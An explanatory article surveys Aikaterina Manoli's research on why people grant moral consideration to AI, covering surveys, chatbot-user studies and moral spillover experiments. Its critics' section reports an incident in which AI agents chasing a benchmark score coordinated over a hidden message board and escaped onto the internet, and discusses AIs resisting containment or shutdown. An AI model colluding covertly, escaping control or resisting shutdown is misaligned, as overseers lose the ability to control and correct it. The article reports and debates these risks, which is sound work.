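# Aikaterina Manoli on what leads people to grant moral consideration to AI

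## Manoli's research and why public attitudes to AI might matter

Aikaterina (Katerina) Manoli is a psychologist and cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of her work concerns moral consideration, which means treating a being's interests as mattering for its own sake. Nearly everyone gives it to other people, many give some to dogs, and most give little or none to a chatbot. Manoli and her co-authors study how people's moral consideration for an AI depends on what it is made of, how human it seems, how much of a mind people see in it, and what other AIs have done.

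Manoli works at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies how societies come to grant moral consideration to some beings and not others. Her staff profile there, *Katerina Manoli*, describes her as a Research Scientist with a PhD from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Her papers also list the Max Planck Institute as an affiliation. Almost all of her research on this topic is collaborative, and she has worked repeatedly with two colleagues from the Sentience Institute, research fellow Janet Pauketat and co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis.

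The main publications are listed below. Where the year beside a title is earlier than the publication date, a preprint appeared first.

- May 2023: Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed research on moral spillover, the transfer of a moral attitude or behaviour from one being or setting to another. Manoli is the first of the essay's two authors.
- March 2025: Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two experiments on whether one AI's misconduct changes how people judge other AIs. Manoli is first author.
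- April 2025: Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, reported three waves of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, with 3,500 responses from US adults. Manoli is the last of four authors.
- April 2026: Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of the companion chatbot Replika, and held 30 interviews. Manoli is the first of six authors. A preliminary version came out in 2025, as Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, notes.
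- April 2026: Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Manoli is the third of four authors.

The two most recent papers, both from April 2026, are for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The institute is also studying prejudice against artificial materials, beliefs about AI sentience and encounters with robots in Japan.

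### Moral circles, moral patients and perceived minds

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. The historian William Lecky introduced the image in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in 1981. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* (2023) describes it as a set of rings, with full consideration at the centre, reduced consideration further out, minimal consideration at the frontier and none beyond. Most Americans, for example, place a household dog well inside their circle and a broiler chicken near or past the edge.

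Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, distinguish the moral circle that people report from the one their choices imply, and their US figures show how far the two can differ. About 87% of US adults believe that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet about 99% of those animals live on factory farms, and the share of vegetarians has stayed near 5 or 6% since 1999. Nearly everything that Manoli and her colleagues measure about AI concerns the self-reported circle.

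A second distinction is between moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly, and moral patients, who can be wronged or benefited and so deserve moral concern. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, since people think it is wrong to hurt a baby but don't blame it for crying. An AI could in principle be an agent, a patient, both or neither.

In their essay, Manoli and Pauketat take the philosophical position that an AI's own conduct does not settle whether it deserves moral concern. On their view, even an AI that could not tell right from wrong, or did not care how anyone treated it, would have a claim to decent treatment if it were a moral patient. Most legal systems treat prisoners in a similar way, taking away their liberty but still protecting them from torture. The principle fits ordinary psychology less well. Manoli and colleagues cite four experiments by another team in which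 participants withheld sympathy from people who had behaved badly, even when the bad behaviour was unrelated to their suffering. The principle describes how Manoli and Pauketat think people should reason, and experiments can test whether people do reason that way about AI.

Psychologists use the term mind perception for how far people credit a being with thoughts and feelings, whether or not it has any. A driver who pleads with a car on a cold morning is briefly treating it as something that could be persuaded, even though it has no mind. People can also fail to recognize a mind that does exist. When the biologist Donald Griffin wrote about animal awareness around 1981, colleagues widely dismissed the subject. In 2012, a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the brain structures that generate consciousness.

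For their survey, Anthis and colleagues go further and treat sentience (the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain) as a label that people attach to things rather than a fact about them. This is sensible for a survey, since people's answers depend on what they believe. But it doesn't work for the ethical argument that motivates the survey, because if sentience were only a label, nobody could be wrong to withhold it.

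### The argument for studying attitudes now

Anthis and Paez argue that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent, because moral reasoning is partly about how our choices affect others, and anything that can feel better or worse can be affected. Their argument does not require that all these beings matter equally, or that only they matter. They add that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them.

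The Sentience Institute argues that if any AI turned out to be sentient, there could soon be a great many sentient digital minds, because they would be easy to create and copy. It does not claim that any present system can suffer, but it says that AI is becoming more advanced and that some developers may aim at features people associate with sentience. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) adds that people may not grant such beings enough consideration, and concludes that there is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. This is an expected-value argument, which multiplies a small probability by a huge population. Readers who distrust such reasoning about the far future will find the whole research programme less pressing, and survey results should not change their minds.

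The main reason to expect people to exclude sentient AIs from moral concern is how people have treated animals. Some future AIs may look and talk like people, but Manoli and Pauketat also imagine a sentient algorithm with no body, or a sentient robot the size of a cell. If people's concern depends on appearance, material or purpose, beings like these could be denied it however much they felt.

The authors claim only that the well-being of future AIs depends in part on human moral consideration. As evidence that attitudes affect treatment, Anthis and Paez rely on the British slave trade, which Parliament outlawed in 1807 although it was highly profitable. They read the historical evidence as showing that a moral movement did more to end the trade than economics did. Factory farming suggests a weaker link, since it persists even though many people believe that animals feel pain. Anthis and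 colleagues partly answer this by noting that people often vote for rules they would not follow unprompted. For example, large majorities have backed compulsory recycling in places where few people had recycled voluntarily. Attitudes may therefore matter more through law than through individual kindness, and the institute also puts its hopes in law.

The last step in the argument is that attitudes can change, and that changing them now would make a lasting difference. There is some evidence that they can change. In one experiment that Anthis and colleagues describe, participants who read replies to common misconceptions about AI rights became more favourable to those rights, most of all when the text gave examples of nonhumans that already had legal rights and duties. There is very little evidence that changing attitudes now would make a lasting difference. Manoli and Pauketat hope that more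 consideration for AIs today might improve conditions for sentient AIs hundreds of years from now, but they concede that nobody has shown even a long-term change in how people regard AI. The historical evidence is suggestive at best. William Wilberforce campaigned against slavery and also helped to found a society against cruelty to animals, but a humane temperament would explain both, even if his work against slavery didn't lead to his work for animals. Anthis and Paez raise a version of this worry, with economic growth as the common cause.

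They also report an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2013 that changing long-term values should not be a priority for people trying to do the most good. His reasons were that values shift anyway as people reflect, and that a contest between rival values may be zero-sum. His objection allows that AIs might matter, but two more recent objections concede less.

### The case against treating AIs as moral patients or persons

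Under Anthis and Paez's neutral definition, a moral circle has expanded if beings that used to get less than full consideration now get more, so an expansion can be a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later led AI work at Microsoft, thinks that expanding the circle to include AI would be disastrous. In September 2026, he argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs do not feel or suffer and that developers must not train them to act as though they did (Suleyman, 2026).

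Suleyman is criticizing Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, and wrote there that it was not sure whether Claude is a moral patient. Suleyman calls the result circular. The company trains the model on text about its uncertain moral status, the model then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may be a moral patient. He seems right that such testimony is unreliable, but the same applies to the testimony of a model that has learned to deny having feelings.

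Suleyman's second complaint is that Anthropic teaches Claude human traits, such as curiosity about its own existence, so that users meet something that presents itself as having a self and a welfare to protect. His third is that consciousness probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, whereas language models have no body to keep in balance and so lack the kind of material from which experience is generally thought to arise. Suleyman grants that the science is not settled, so his argument does not establish the flat claim in the essay's first line that AIs are not conscious.

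This biological argument is distinct from substratism, which means giving a being less moral weight *because of* what it is made of. The Sentience Institute's view that material is irrelevant to how much a sentient being matters is consistent with Suleyman's view that material is evidence about whether a being is sentient. A survey respondent who gives silicon beings a low score may therefore be prejudiced, or may agree with Suleyman about the biology.

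Suleyman's case rests at least as much on control as on consciousness. An AI that believed it had rights might resist the people trying to contain it. He cites an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, coordinated through a hidden message board and broke out onto the internet. He asks readers to imagine the same agents convinced that humans had unjustly imprisoned them. But the agents escaped without that belief, so the incident cannot show how much worse the belief would make things. The Sentience Institute makes the opposite prediction, that aligning AI with human interests may be very difficult if humans leave AIs outside the moral circle or if the two sides come to see each other as enemies. Neither prediction is based on a direct test.

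The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, make a narrower argument in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper of November 2026. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personhood for today's leading AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. In their view, natural personhood, the kind humans have, requires a consciousness that can ground it. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness to ground personhood, a problem that grows as AI systems come to work in swarms. They warn that juristic personhood, the kind companies have, could lead to machine corporations and to humans losing control. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*,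 writes that it would be wrong to dismiss AI personhood merely because the candidates are made of silicon.

Granting personhood goes much further than granting moral consideration. The law protects dogs from cruelty without letting them vote or own a house. Someone could agree with everything Hoel and Aguirre say about persons and still think that a sentient AI's pain would matter morally. But Hoel and Aguirre do disagree with the Sentience Institute, which regards legal personhood as an important way of respecting sentient beings' interests.

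Legal scholars Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to concerns about control in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, arguing that AIs could have rights and still be switched off. They examine US law, assuming that some future AIs are natural persons, and conclude that courts could allow a reversible suspension, with the system's weights and state kept in storage, in almost every case where safety required it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument answers the fear that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but not the worry that an AI that believed it had rights would prevent people from using the switch.

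### What psychology can and cannot settle

Psychologists can find out how many people believe that some AI is sentient, who they are, and what changes their minds. In the 2023 AIMS survey, one in five US adults believed this. Legislators can learn something about the electorate from that figure, but it isn't evidence about whether any AI is sentient.

Experiments have the same limit. In the four that Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran, the supposedly sentient AI was a few sentences of text. Participants' answers can show how believing an AI is sentient affects moral judgment, but not whether any real system is sentient, and the researchers do not suggest otherwise.

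The Sentience Institute, which conducts this research, wants a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, and hopes its work will help activists and lawmakers bring one about. It therefore has a reason to welcome signs of public concern for AI. Manoli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data and posted their materials and analysis code, which makes the results harder to slant and easier to check. People can still dispute the choice of questions and what the answers imply.

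Psychology does bear on the moral question in one indirect way. If people feel more concern for a robot when designers give it a face, and a face has nothing to do with the capacity to feel, then that added concern is a poor guide to which robots deserve it. An experiment can show whether faces raise concern, but whether they have anything to do with the capacity to feel is a question for neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, where Suleyman, Hoel and the Sentience Institute disagree.

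## Substratism, anthropomorphism and perceived mind among the public and chatbot users

In their 2023 essay, Manoli and Pauketat named substrate, the material a being is made of, among the features that might override sentience in people's judgments about AI. Other researchers had already treated this as a possible prejudice, called substratism. By 2021 Ali Ladak, a co-author on two of Manoli's papers, and his colleagues had a questionnaire for it. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested substratism alongside fifteen other traits and attitudes that might explain who cares about AIs. Manoli did not co-write that paper, but she reuses questionnaires from it in her own.

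### What the questionnaires measure

Participants in the 2022 survey rated six statements about substratism from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." People who score high are expected to give AIs less moral consideration and, if the scale measures substratism, to do so because of what AIs are made of. But the quoted statement doesn't mention material, so people can also agree with it because, like Suleyman, they think AIs feel nothing.

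In these surveys, anthropomorphism is how readily a respondent sees human qualities in nonhuman things. Pauketat and Anthis asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" and a similar question about cheetahs' emotions. Someone who sees feelings in many things should find it easy to see them in an AI, and then to think those feelings matter.

Techno-animism, the belief that machines can have souls or spirits, is closely related to anthropomorphism. A typical questionnaire item is "Artificial beings contain a spirit." A spirit need not be humanlike, so a person could believe a car has one without thinking the car makes plans. Theorists have traced the belief to the combination of Shinto religion and humanlike social robots in Japan. Pauketat and Anthis expected techno-animism to increase moral consideration of AI, and knew of no earlier study that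 had measured it in adults.

For mind perception, respondents rate from 0 to 100 how far current AIs can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational. Psychologists expect perceived feeling in particular to raise moral concern, because people usually see moral patients as beings that can experience things. But the four ratings are averaged together, so a respondent who gives AI 100 on both thinking items and 0 on both feeling items averages 50. In the 2022 data, ratings of thinking and emotion fell into separate clusters, so a middling average is weak evidence of whether people believe that AIs can suffer.

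### Which factors predicted concern in 2022

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the 283 who passed an attention check. The sample was young (34 on average), 60% female and fairly liberal. Participants rated the minds of current and future AIs, and said whether those AIs' feelings were worth as much as human feelings. They placed 12 kinds of being, from family members to apple trees and robots, nearer to or further from the centre of their moral circle. They also said whether fairness applies to AIs, whether they would campaign for AI rights and which protective policies they would support. They could also give some of a $2 bonus to charity.

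People saw much more mind in future AIs than in the AIs of 2021, with average ratings of 55 and 36 out of 100.

The table gives standardized regression coefficients for three of the outcomes. A coefficient of 0.48 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the factor is expected to be 0.48 standard deviations higher on the outcome than someone who matches them on the model's other factors. Values in brackets were too close to zero to rule out chance after Pauketat and Anthis corrected for the number of tests.

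| Factor | Excluding AIs from fairness | Mind seen in future AIs | Breadth of the whole moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 | −0.30 | (−0.18) |
| Techno-animism | −0.38 | 0.28 | (0.02) |
| Science-fiction fan identity | −0.36 | 0.30 | (0.07) |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | −0.29 | 0.19 | (0.08) |
| Felt overlap between humans and AIs | −0.15 | 0.18 | (0.00) |
| Anthropomorphism | (−0.07) | (0.08) | (0.07) |

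Substratism, techno-animism, science-fiction fandom and positive emotions were the strongest and most consistent predictors across the survey. Anthropomorphism predicted only how much mind people saw in current AIs and how much they valued those AIs' feelings, which was less than Pauketat and Anthis had expected. None of the factors in the table reliably predicted how wide a moral circle people drew overall, so concern for AIs does not seem to be simply a by-product of broader moral concern.

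The order of the analysis favors some factors. Pauketat and Anthis added factors in stages, from demographics to emotions, and each coefficient controls only for factors added in the same stage or earlier. They added science-fiction fandom before substratism, so the fandom coefficient doesn't control for substratism. Substratism faced a stricter test because its coefficient controls for every other factor except emotions.

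None of these numbers shows what causes what. With the other factors held equal, each extra point on the 7-point substratism scale went with 0.56 of a point more on the 7-point exclusion scale. If one person scores 5 on substratism and another scores 3, the predicted difference in their exclusion scores is about 1.1 points. Persuading the first person down to 3 might not close that gap, because they may have decided long ago that robots don't matter and agree with the substratism statements as a result. The two questionnaires also overlap. One exclusion item was disagreement with "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", which is close to the substratism item reversed, so part of the 0.56 probably comes from people answering much the same question twice.

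The donations were a poor check on all this. People gave 29 cents on average, and the best predictor was a diet that restricted animal products, which is unsurprising because the two most popular charities were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund.

Newer work deals with some of these problems. Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*, ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants, again without Manoli. They built an eight-item scale of substratism and found that high scorers were more likely to put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable donations. Sabine Hossenfelder, in *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, describes one of the tasks. Participants imagined digital versions of people and pigs that think, remember, enjoy things and suffer just as the originals do. They would rather save one flesh-and-blood person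 than roughly 1,000 digital people, and they showed the same preference at the same ratio for pigs, which loyalty to their own species can't explain.

Participants were told that the digital and real pigs feel equally, which should in principle separate prejudice about material from doubt about machine sentience. But they may not have believed this, and anyone who thinks the digital pigs feel nothing will save the real pig however many digital pigs are at stake. Ladak and colleagues also found that substratism was weakly linked or unrelated to other prejudices. There was a hint of this in 2022, when substratism correlated at only 0.16 with a preference for social hierarchy, which correlates more strongly with speciesism, the devaluing of animals because of their species. Substratism doesn't seem to come from a general preference for ranking groups.

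### Forecasts of a world with sentient AI

Some of the same beliefs did better in a larger and more representative sample. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed answers from 2,401 US adults surveyed in 2021 and 2023. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs were widespread, then rated from 1 to 5 how far people would exploit these AIs for labour, treat them cruelly and use them in research. They also rated how important an issue AI welfare would be, how necessary advocacy for AI rights would be, and how much it would matter to reduce the share of unhappy AIs.

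Perceived mind and anthropomorphism predicted higher ratings on all six forecasts, and techno-animism did so on all except research use. The standardized coefficients were modest, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, and the largest was 0.26, between techno-animism and the view that advocacy would be necessary. So people who saw more mind in today's AIs expected both more mistreatment and more need to prevent it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that such people may be picturing AIs as persons whom society wrongs.

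That is plausible, but some respondents may also simply have put every slider further to the right, which would fit the positive correlations among all six forecasts. The forecasts also don't quite measure moral consideration, since a person can expect cruelty to AIs without minding it.

Anthropomorphism predicted better here than in 2022, probably because the earlier questions included animals, while these asked only about robots, computers, AIs and digital simulations. This version correlated at 0.68 with perceived mind and at 0.75 with techno-animism. Correlations that high make the three questionnaires hard to tell apart, so there may be no good answer to which of them drives the forecasts.

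### The AIMS survey

These forecasts came from the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021 to track what US adults think about AI, and sentient AI in particular. Polling companies recruit respondents to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. All respondents get the same definition of sentience, so that they are answering about the same thing.

Anthis and colleagues combined 1,232 responses from late 2021, 1,169 from spring 2023 and 1,099 from a supplementary survey in 2023. Perceived mind in AIs and moral concern for them both rose between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. But the Sentience Institute's own report on the main 2023 wave found significant changes since 2021 in only nine of the 93 answers it compared, including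 that people felt more threatened by AI.

The newest published wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 17% of 1,099 respondents believed that sentient AIs already exist, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. The raw figures for the two previous main waves were 16% and 18%, so belief in sentient AI hardly changed as chatbots came into everyday use. Support for a ban rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The 62% is lower than the 69% that Anthis and colleagues give for the same year, which is a reason to compare waves only within one report. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but Pauketat gave no results from it in her end-of-year summary.

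If the 38% who supported rights in 2023 and the 69% who supported a ban are shares of the same group, at least 7% of that group must have supported both, since the figures add up to 107%. The true overlap could be much larger. Supporting both is consistent, because the ban is about whether anyone should make a sentient AI and the rights would apply only if one existed. Similarly, many people oppose breeding dogs that can barely breathe but still want those already born to get veterinary care.

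It is less clear that people support the ban for the AIs' sake. In their survey of chatbot users, Manoli and colleagues count support for a ban as practical moral consideration, presumably because an AI that nobody builds cannot suffer. The AIMS data for 2021 and 2023 suggest that fear is the more common motive. Support for bans on sentient AI and on merging humans with machines correlated at 0.47 with seeing AI as a threat, and at −0.12 with seeing minds in it. Much of the support for a ban is probably self-defence, so counting it alongside support for AI rights would overstate the public's compassion for AIs.

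### Why belief in sentient AI looks higher in some studies than in others

The 17% figure is surprising given experiments in which people credit AI with almost no inner life. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) asked participants to imagine future AIs indistinguishable from humans in looks, behaviour and abilities. Across five experiments with 3,455 people, the average participant rated even the most advanced of these about as conscious as an ant, far below a chimpanzee. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak and colleagues, 2025) covered current systems. Its 975 participants rated 26 AIs and other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

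The results can be reconciled because AIMS respondents say whether *any* existing AI is sentient, while Ladak and Caviola averaged ratings of how conscious a particular AI would be. An average can be low even when a minority gives high ratings. If 17 people in 100 rated an AI at 60 out of 100 and everyone else rated it at zero, the average would be about 10. Ladak and Caviola did find many very low ratings and some very high ones for their more advanced systems.

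Recruitment also affects the results. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire to a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, which much of the research on digital minds relies on. Only 11% of them believed in sentient AI, against 17% of the representative sample, and they showed less moral concern for AIs. Of the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with an AI, against 29% of the representative sample, so their lower concern was not due to knowing less about the technology. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. The 2022 study also used Prolific, so its averages may be too low for the country as a whole, but the links it found between attitudes could still hold.

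Ladak and Caviola's participants gave higher ratings when the AI had a physical body, when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain, when experts vouched for its consciousness and when they had formed an emotional connection with it. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. People therefore seem to also care about an AI's history, whereas a strict substratist should care only about what it is made of now.

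### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Most AIMS respondents have little experience with AI, so their answers are largely about things they have read about or imagined. Manoli and colleagues instead studied regular chatbot users. Their paper, which first appeared as "She's Like a Person but Better", covers 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, which its makers sell as a friend or partner. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them on Prolific and in Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups, and interviewed 15 users of each chatbot.

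Users ranked 16 roles by how well each described their chatbot. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, while Replika users ranked "friend" highest. Replika users also ranked "human" much higher than ChatGPT users did, but they didn't rank it above "assistant". Many Replika users were using their companion to get things done.

The group of users who treated their chatbot more like a person also saw more mind in it and gave it more moral standing. Replika users scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on perceived mind, 1.1 higher on sentience and 0.8 higher on whether the chatbot should have rights. The gap was largest for love, at 1.3, and smaller for personhood, at 0.6, which was measured with items such as "[name] is a person". The two groups did not differ reliably on whether their chatbot could tell right from wrong, so Replika users saw their chatbot as more capable of feeling but hardly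 more of a moral agent.

Much less of this carried over to AI in general. Replika users scored 0.8 of a standard deviation higher on whether AIs deserve respectful treatment, but only 0.35 higher on moral concern for AIs. In both groups of users, people who wanted rights for their own chatbot tended to want them for all AIs, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are less impressive than they sound because the paired items were so similar. For example, one item said that nobody should be able to "turn off or kill" the chatbot, and its counterpart said the same about AIs.

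Even among devoted Replika users, only about 28% thought that some AI was already sentient, though this was well above the public figure. From the interviews, Manoli and colleagues describe "bounded personhood", in which people formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience and rights. Part of the appeal came from qualities that humans lack, such as constant availability and endless patience. People can evidently love and rely on a chatbot without deciding that it can be wronged, which is difficult to reconcile with any theory in which treating a machine as a person leads directly to moral concern.

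Heavy use alone doesn't seem to produce belief in AI minds either. Only 9% of the ChatGPT users thought that AI was already sentient, about half the share in the general public, although the answer options differed. Replika users may differ because of the product, with its avatars, pet names and talk of feelings, or because of the people who choose it. They scored higher on techno-animism and anthropomorphism, reported more depression, and had less education and lower incomes. Someone who already believes that machines have spirits has more reason to download a digital companion. Manoli and colleagues surveyed people who had been using their chatbots for at least a month, so separating the two explanations would require surveying new users before their first conversation and again some months later.

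## How moral judgments spread from one AI to others

Replika users' high regard for their own chatbot only partly carried over to AIs in general. Moral spillover can also be negative, since a person who catches one chatbot in a lie may think worse of the others.

### Kinds of spillover

Manoli and Pauketat divide spillover into three types, borrowed from research on environmental habits. Spillover is behavioural when one action makes a person more likely to take another, as when someone who greets an AI assistant every morning later protects it from mistreatment. It is contextual when the same attitude or behaviour appears in a new setting, as when someone who is rude to an AI at home becomes rude to the AI at work. It is temporal when an act now makes similar acts more frequent much later, as when someone damages one AI on purpose and ends up damaging AIs regularly. The types overlap, since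 the move from home to work also takes time.

These examples are hypothetical, and much of the essay's evidence comes from related fields. One of the closest real cases is a 2016 experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary, in which five- and seven-year-olds with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. That looks like contextual spillover, although families that keep dogs may differ in other ways that make their children gentler. For temporal spillover, the essay cites people who bought eco-friendly products more often a year after they first started. This is close to keeping up a habit, and Manoli and Pauketat concede that a narrower definition of spillover would exclude attitudes that only persist towards the same target.

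People's existing attitudes seem to affect whether spillover happens and in which direction. In one study, contact with a robot made people who already disliked robots more negative about all of them. Similarity also seems to matter. People who switch off the light when they leave a room are more likely to start switching off the computer than to take up an unrelated green habit. By the same logic, affection for a dog might extend to a robot dog but not to a language model without a body.

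Group membership also matters. In one experiment, people refused to turn off a robot teammate even when instructed to, but participants in another identified less with a team made up mostly of robots. Manoli and Pauketat infer that in workplaces where AIs outnumber humans, resentment of AI colleagues could spread to AIs in general. They also cite studies in which a highly autonomous AI made people feel more threatened by AIs as a whole.

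### From good intentions to better treatment

Even when concern spreads, people may not act on it. Someone could come to believe that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle and still not vote for a ban on AI discrimination. Environmental psychologists call this the intention-action gap. The essay cites a meta-analysis which found that adopting one green behaviour often leads people to intend to adopt others, but not necessarily to do so.

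Contact is the intervention with the most evidence behind it. Friendly contact with one robot, swapping personal details with one, and even imagining a pleasant encounter have each improved people's attitudes to robots in general. But if prior attitudes affect the result, contact may work best on people whose attitudes are already positive. Even Replika users, who had long contact with one AI, had only modestly more concern for AIs in general.

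Manoli and Pauketat are more hopeful about core beliefs, meaning strong, long-held beliefs about oneself and the world. People who see themselves as exercisers are better at following through on plans to exercise. Someone who sees themselves as caring about all sentient beings might likewise do more for AIs than someone who is just following the crowd. The essay doesn't explain how to give people such a belief.

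The 2023 essay warns against appeals to guilt. In environmental studies, guilt strengthened people's intention to do one good thing, but doing it relieved the guilt and left them less motivated to do the next. Nobody had tried guilt appeals with AIs when the essay appeared. The contact studies were mostly small, covered few types of AI and often aimed to improve user experience, and none showed a lasting change in moral consideration.

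### The AI Double Standard

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli and colleagues tested whether one AI's misconduct lowers people's opinion of other AIs. This is negative contextual spillover from an individual to a group. Earlier research had shown a similar effect among humans, in which people hold a criminal's blood relatives morally responsible for the crime.

Participants in Study 1 (N = 720) read about an unnamed office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. Coworkers' work suffers, and many of them get scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure, with little effect.

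Participants then used a 1-to-7 scale to rate both the assistant and either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. They rated how likely each was to do wrong, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had forbidden it (bad agency), and to do good, such as risking injury to save someone (good agency). Moral patiency was the average of six items about how the assistant or group should be treated, including whether AIs deserve respect.

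Study 2 (N = 684) used the same story with three changes. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which an earlier group of 124 people had judged to be about midway between a human name like "Jordan" and a machine name like "XZ103". The groups to be rated were now "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. Every participant rated both groups, whether they had read about an AI or a human Ezal.

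The table shows how people rated the group that their assistant belonged to.

| Study and rating | Group | After neutral act | After sabotage | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, bad agency | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Study 1, bad agency | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Study 1, moral patiency | Chatbot assistants | 3.82 | 3.45 | −0.37 |
| Study 1, moral patiency | Human assistants | 5.89 | 5.53 | −0.36 |
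| Study 2, bad agency | All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Study 2, bad agency | All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |
| Study 2, moral patiency | All AIs | 4.28 | 3.65 | −0.63 |
| Study 2, moral patiency | All humans | 6.59 | 6.34 | −0.25 |

In Study 1, sabotage damaged the reputation of both groups, and Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in the amount of damage. The shifts in moral patiency were nearly identical. The shift in bad agency was 0.37 larger for chatbots, just short of significance (p = .07), so Study 1 is weak evidence that people treat the two groups alike in this respect.

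The double standard appeared in Study 2, but only in how much people's opinions changed. One AI's sabotage raised ratings of all AIs' bad agency by 1.10 points, while one human's sabotage raised ratings of all humans' bad agency by 0.10. Even after the sabotage, people thought AIs were less immoral than humans. AIs scored 3.61, below the 4.05 that humans got when Ezal had done nothing wrong.

### How strong the evidence is

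In Study 2, the interaction tests directly whether the shift in bad agency differed between AIs and humans. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 28.50, p < .001), and judging by the standard errors in the preprint, it was between roughly 0.6 and 1.4 points. This is better evidence than the fact that the shift was significant for AIs and not for humans, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the data are too noisy to reveal it. By the same standard errors, the true shift for humans could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 0.14 and a rise of 0.34.

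The results for moral patiency are less clear. Manoli and colleagues report that the fall of 0.25 for humans was not significant (p = .47), but it is more than three times the standard error that their figures imply, which would normally be good evidence of a real fall. These results probably conflict because their test pools the variation in all the ratings, and people disagreed about AIs roughly twice as much as about humans. One human's misconduct probably lowered the moral standing of humans in general slightly. The fall was larger for AIs, but the interaction was weaker here (F = 6.25, p = .01).

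The loss of patiency matters most for moral consideration. Manoli and Pauketat hold that an AI's conduct doesn't settle whether it deserves moral concern, but these participants evidently reasoned otherwise, and they gave lower ratings even to AIs that had done nothing. After the sabotage, Ezal the AI scored 3.64 on patiency, and AIs in general scored almost the same, at 3.65. The human Ezal fell to 4.76, while humans in general stayed at 6.34. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, since people can lose respect for a wrongdoer and still think its suffering matters.

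*2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) describes a separate experiment that varied 11 features of AIs. In that experiment, having a physical body and behaving helpfully towards others raised moral consideration the most.

Participants in Study 2 rated both groups, so Manoli and colleagues could check whether reading about sabotage simply makes people think worse of everyone. The results held after they accounted for ratings of the other group.

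The researchers excluded about 18% of the people they recruited across the two studies, many because they misidentified whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The neutral human condition was the smallest in both studies, with 149 people in Study 2 compared with 183 in the neutral AI condition. A person who "does math calculations" may have sounded like an AI to some participants. If the conditions lost people at different rates, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

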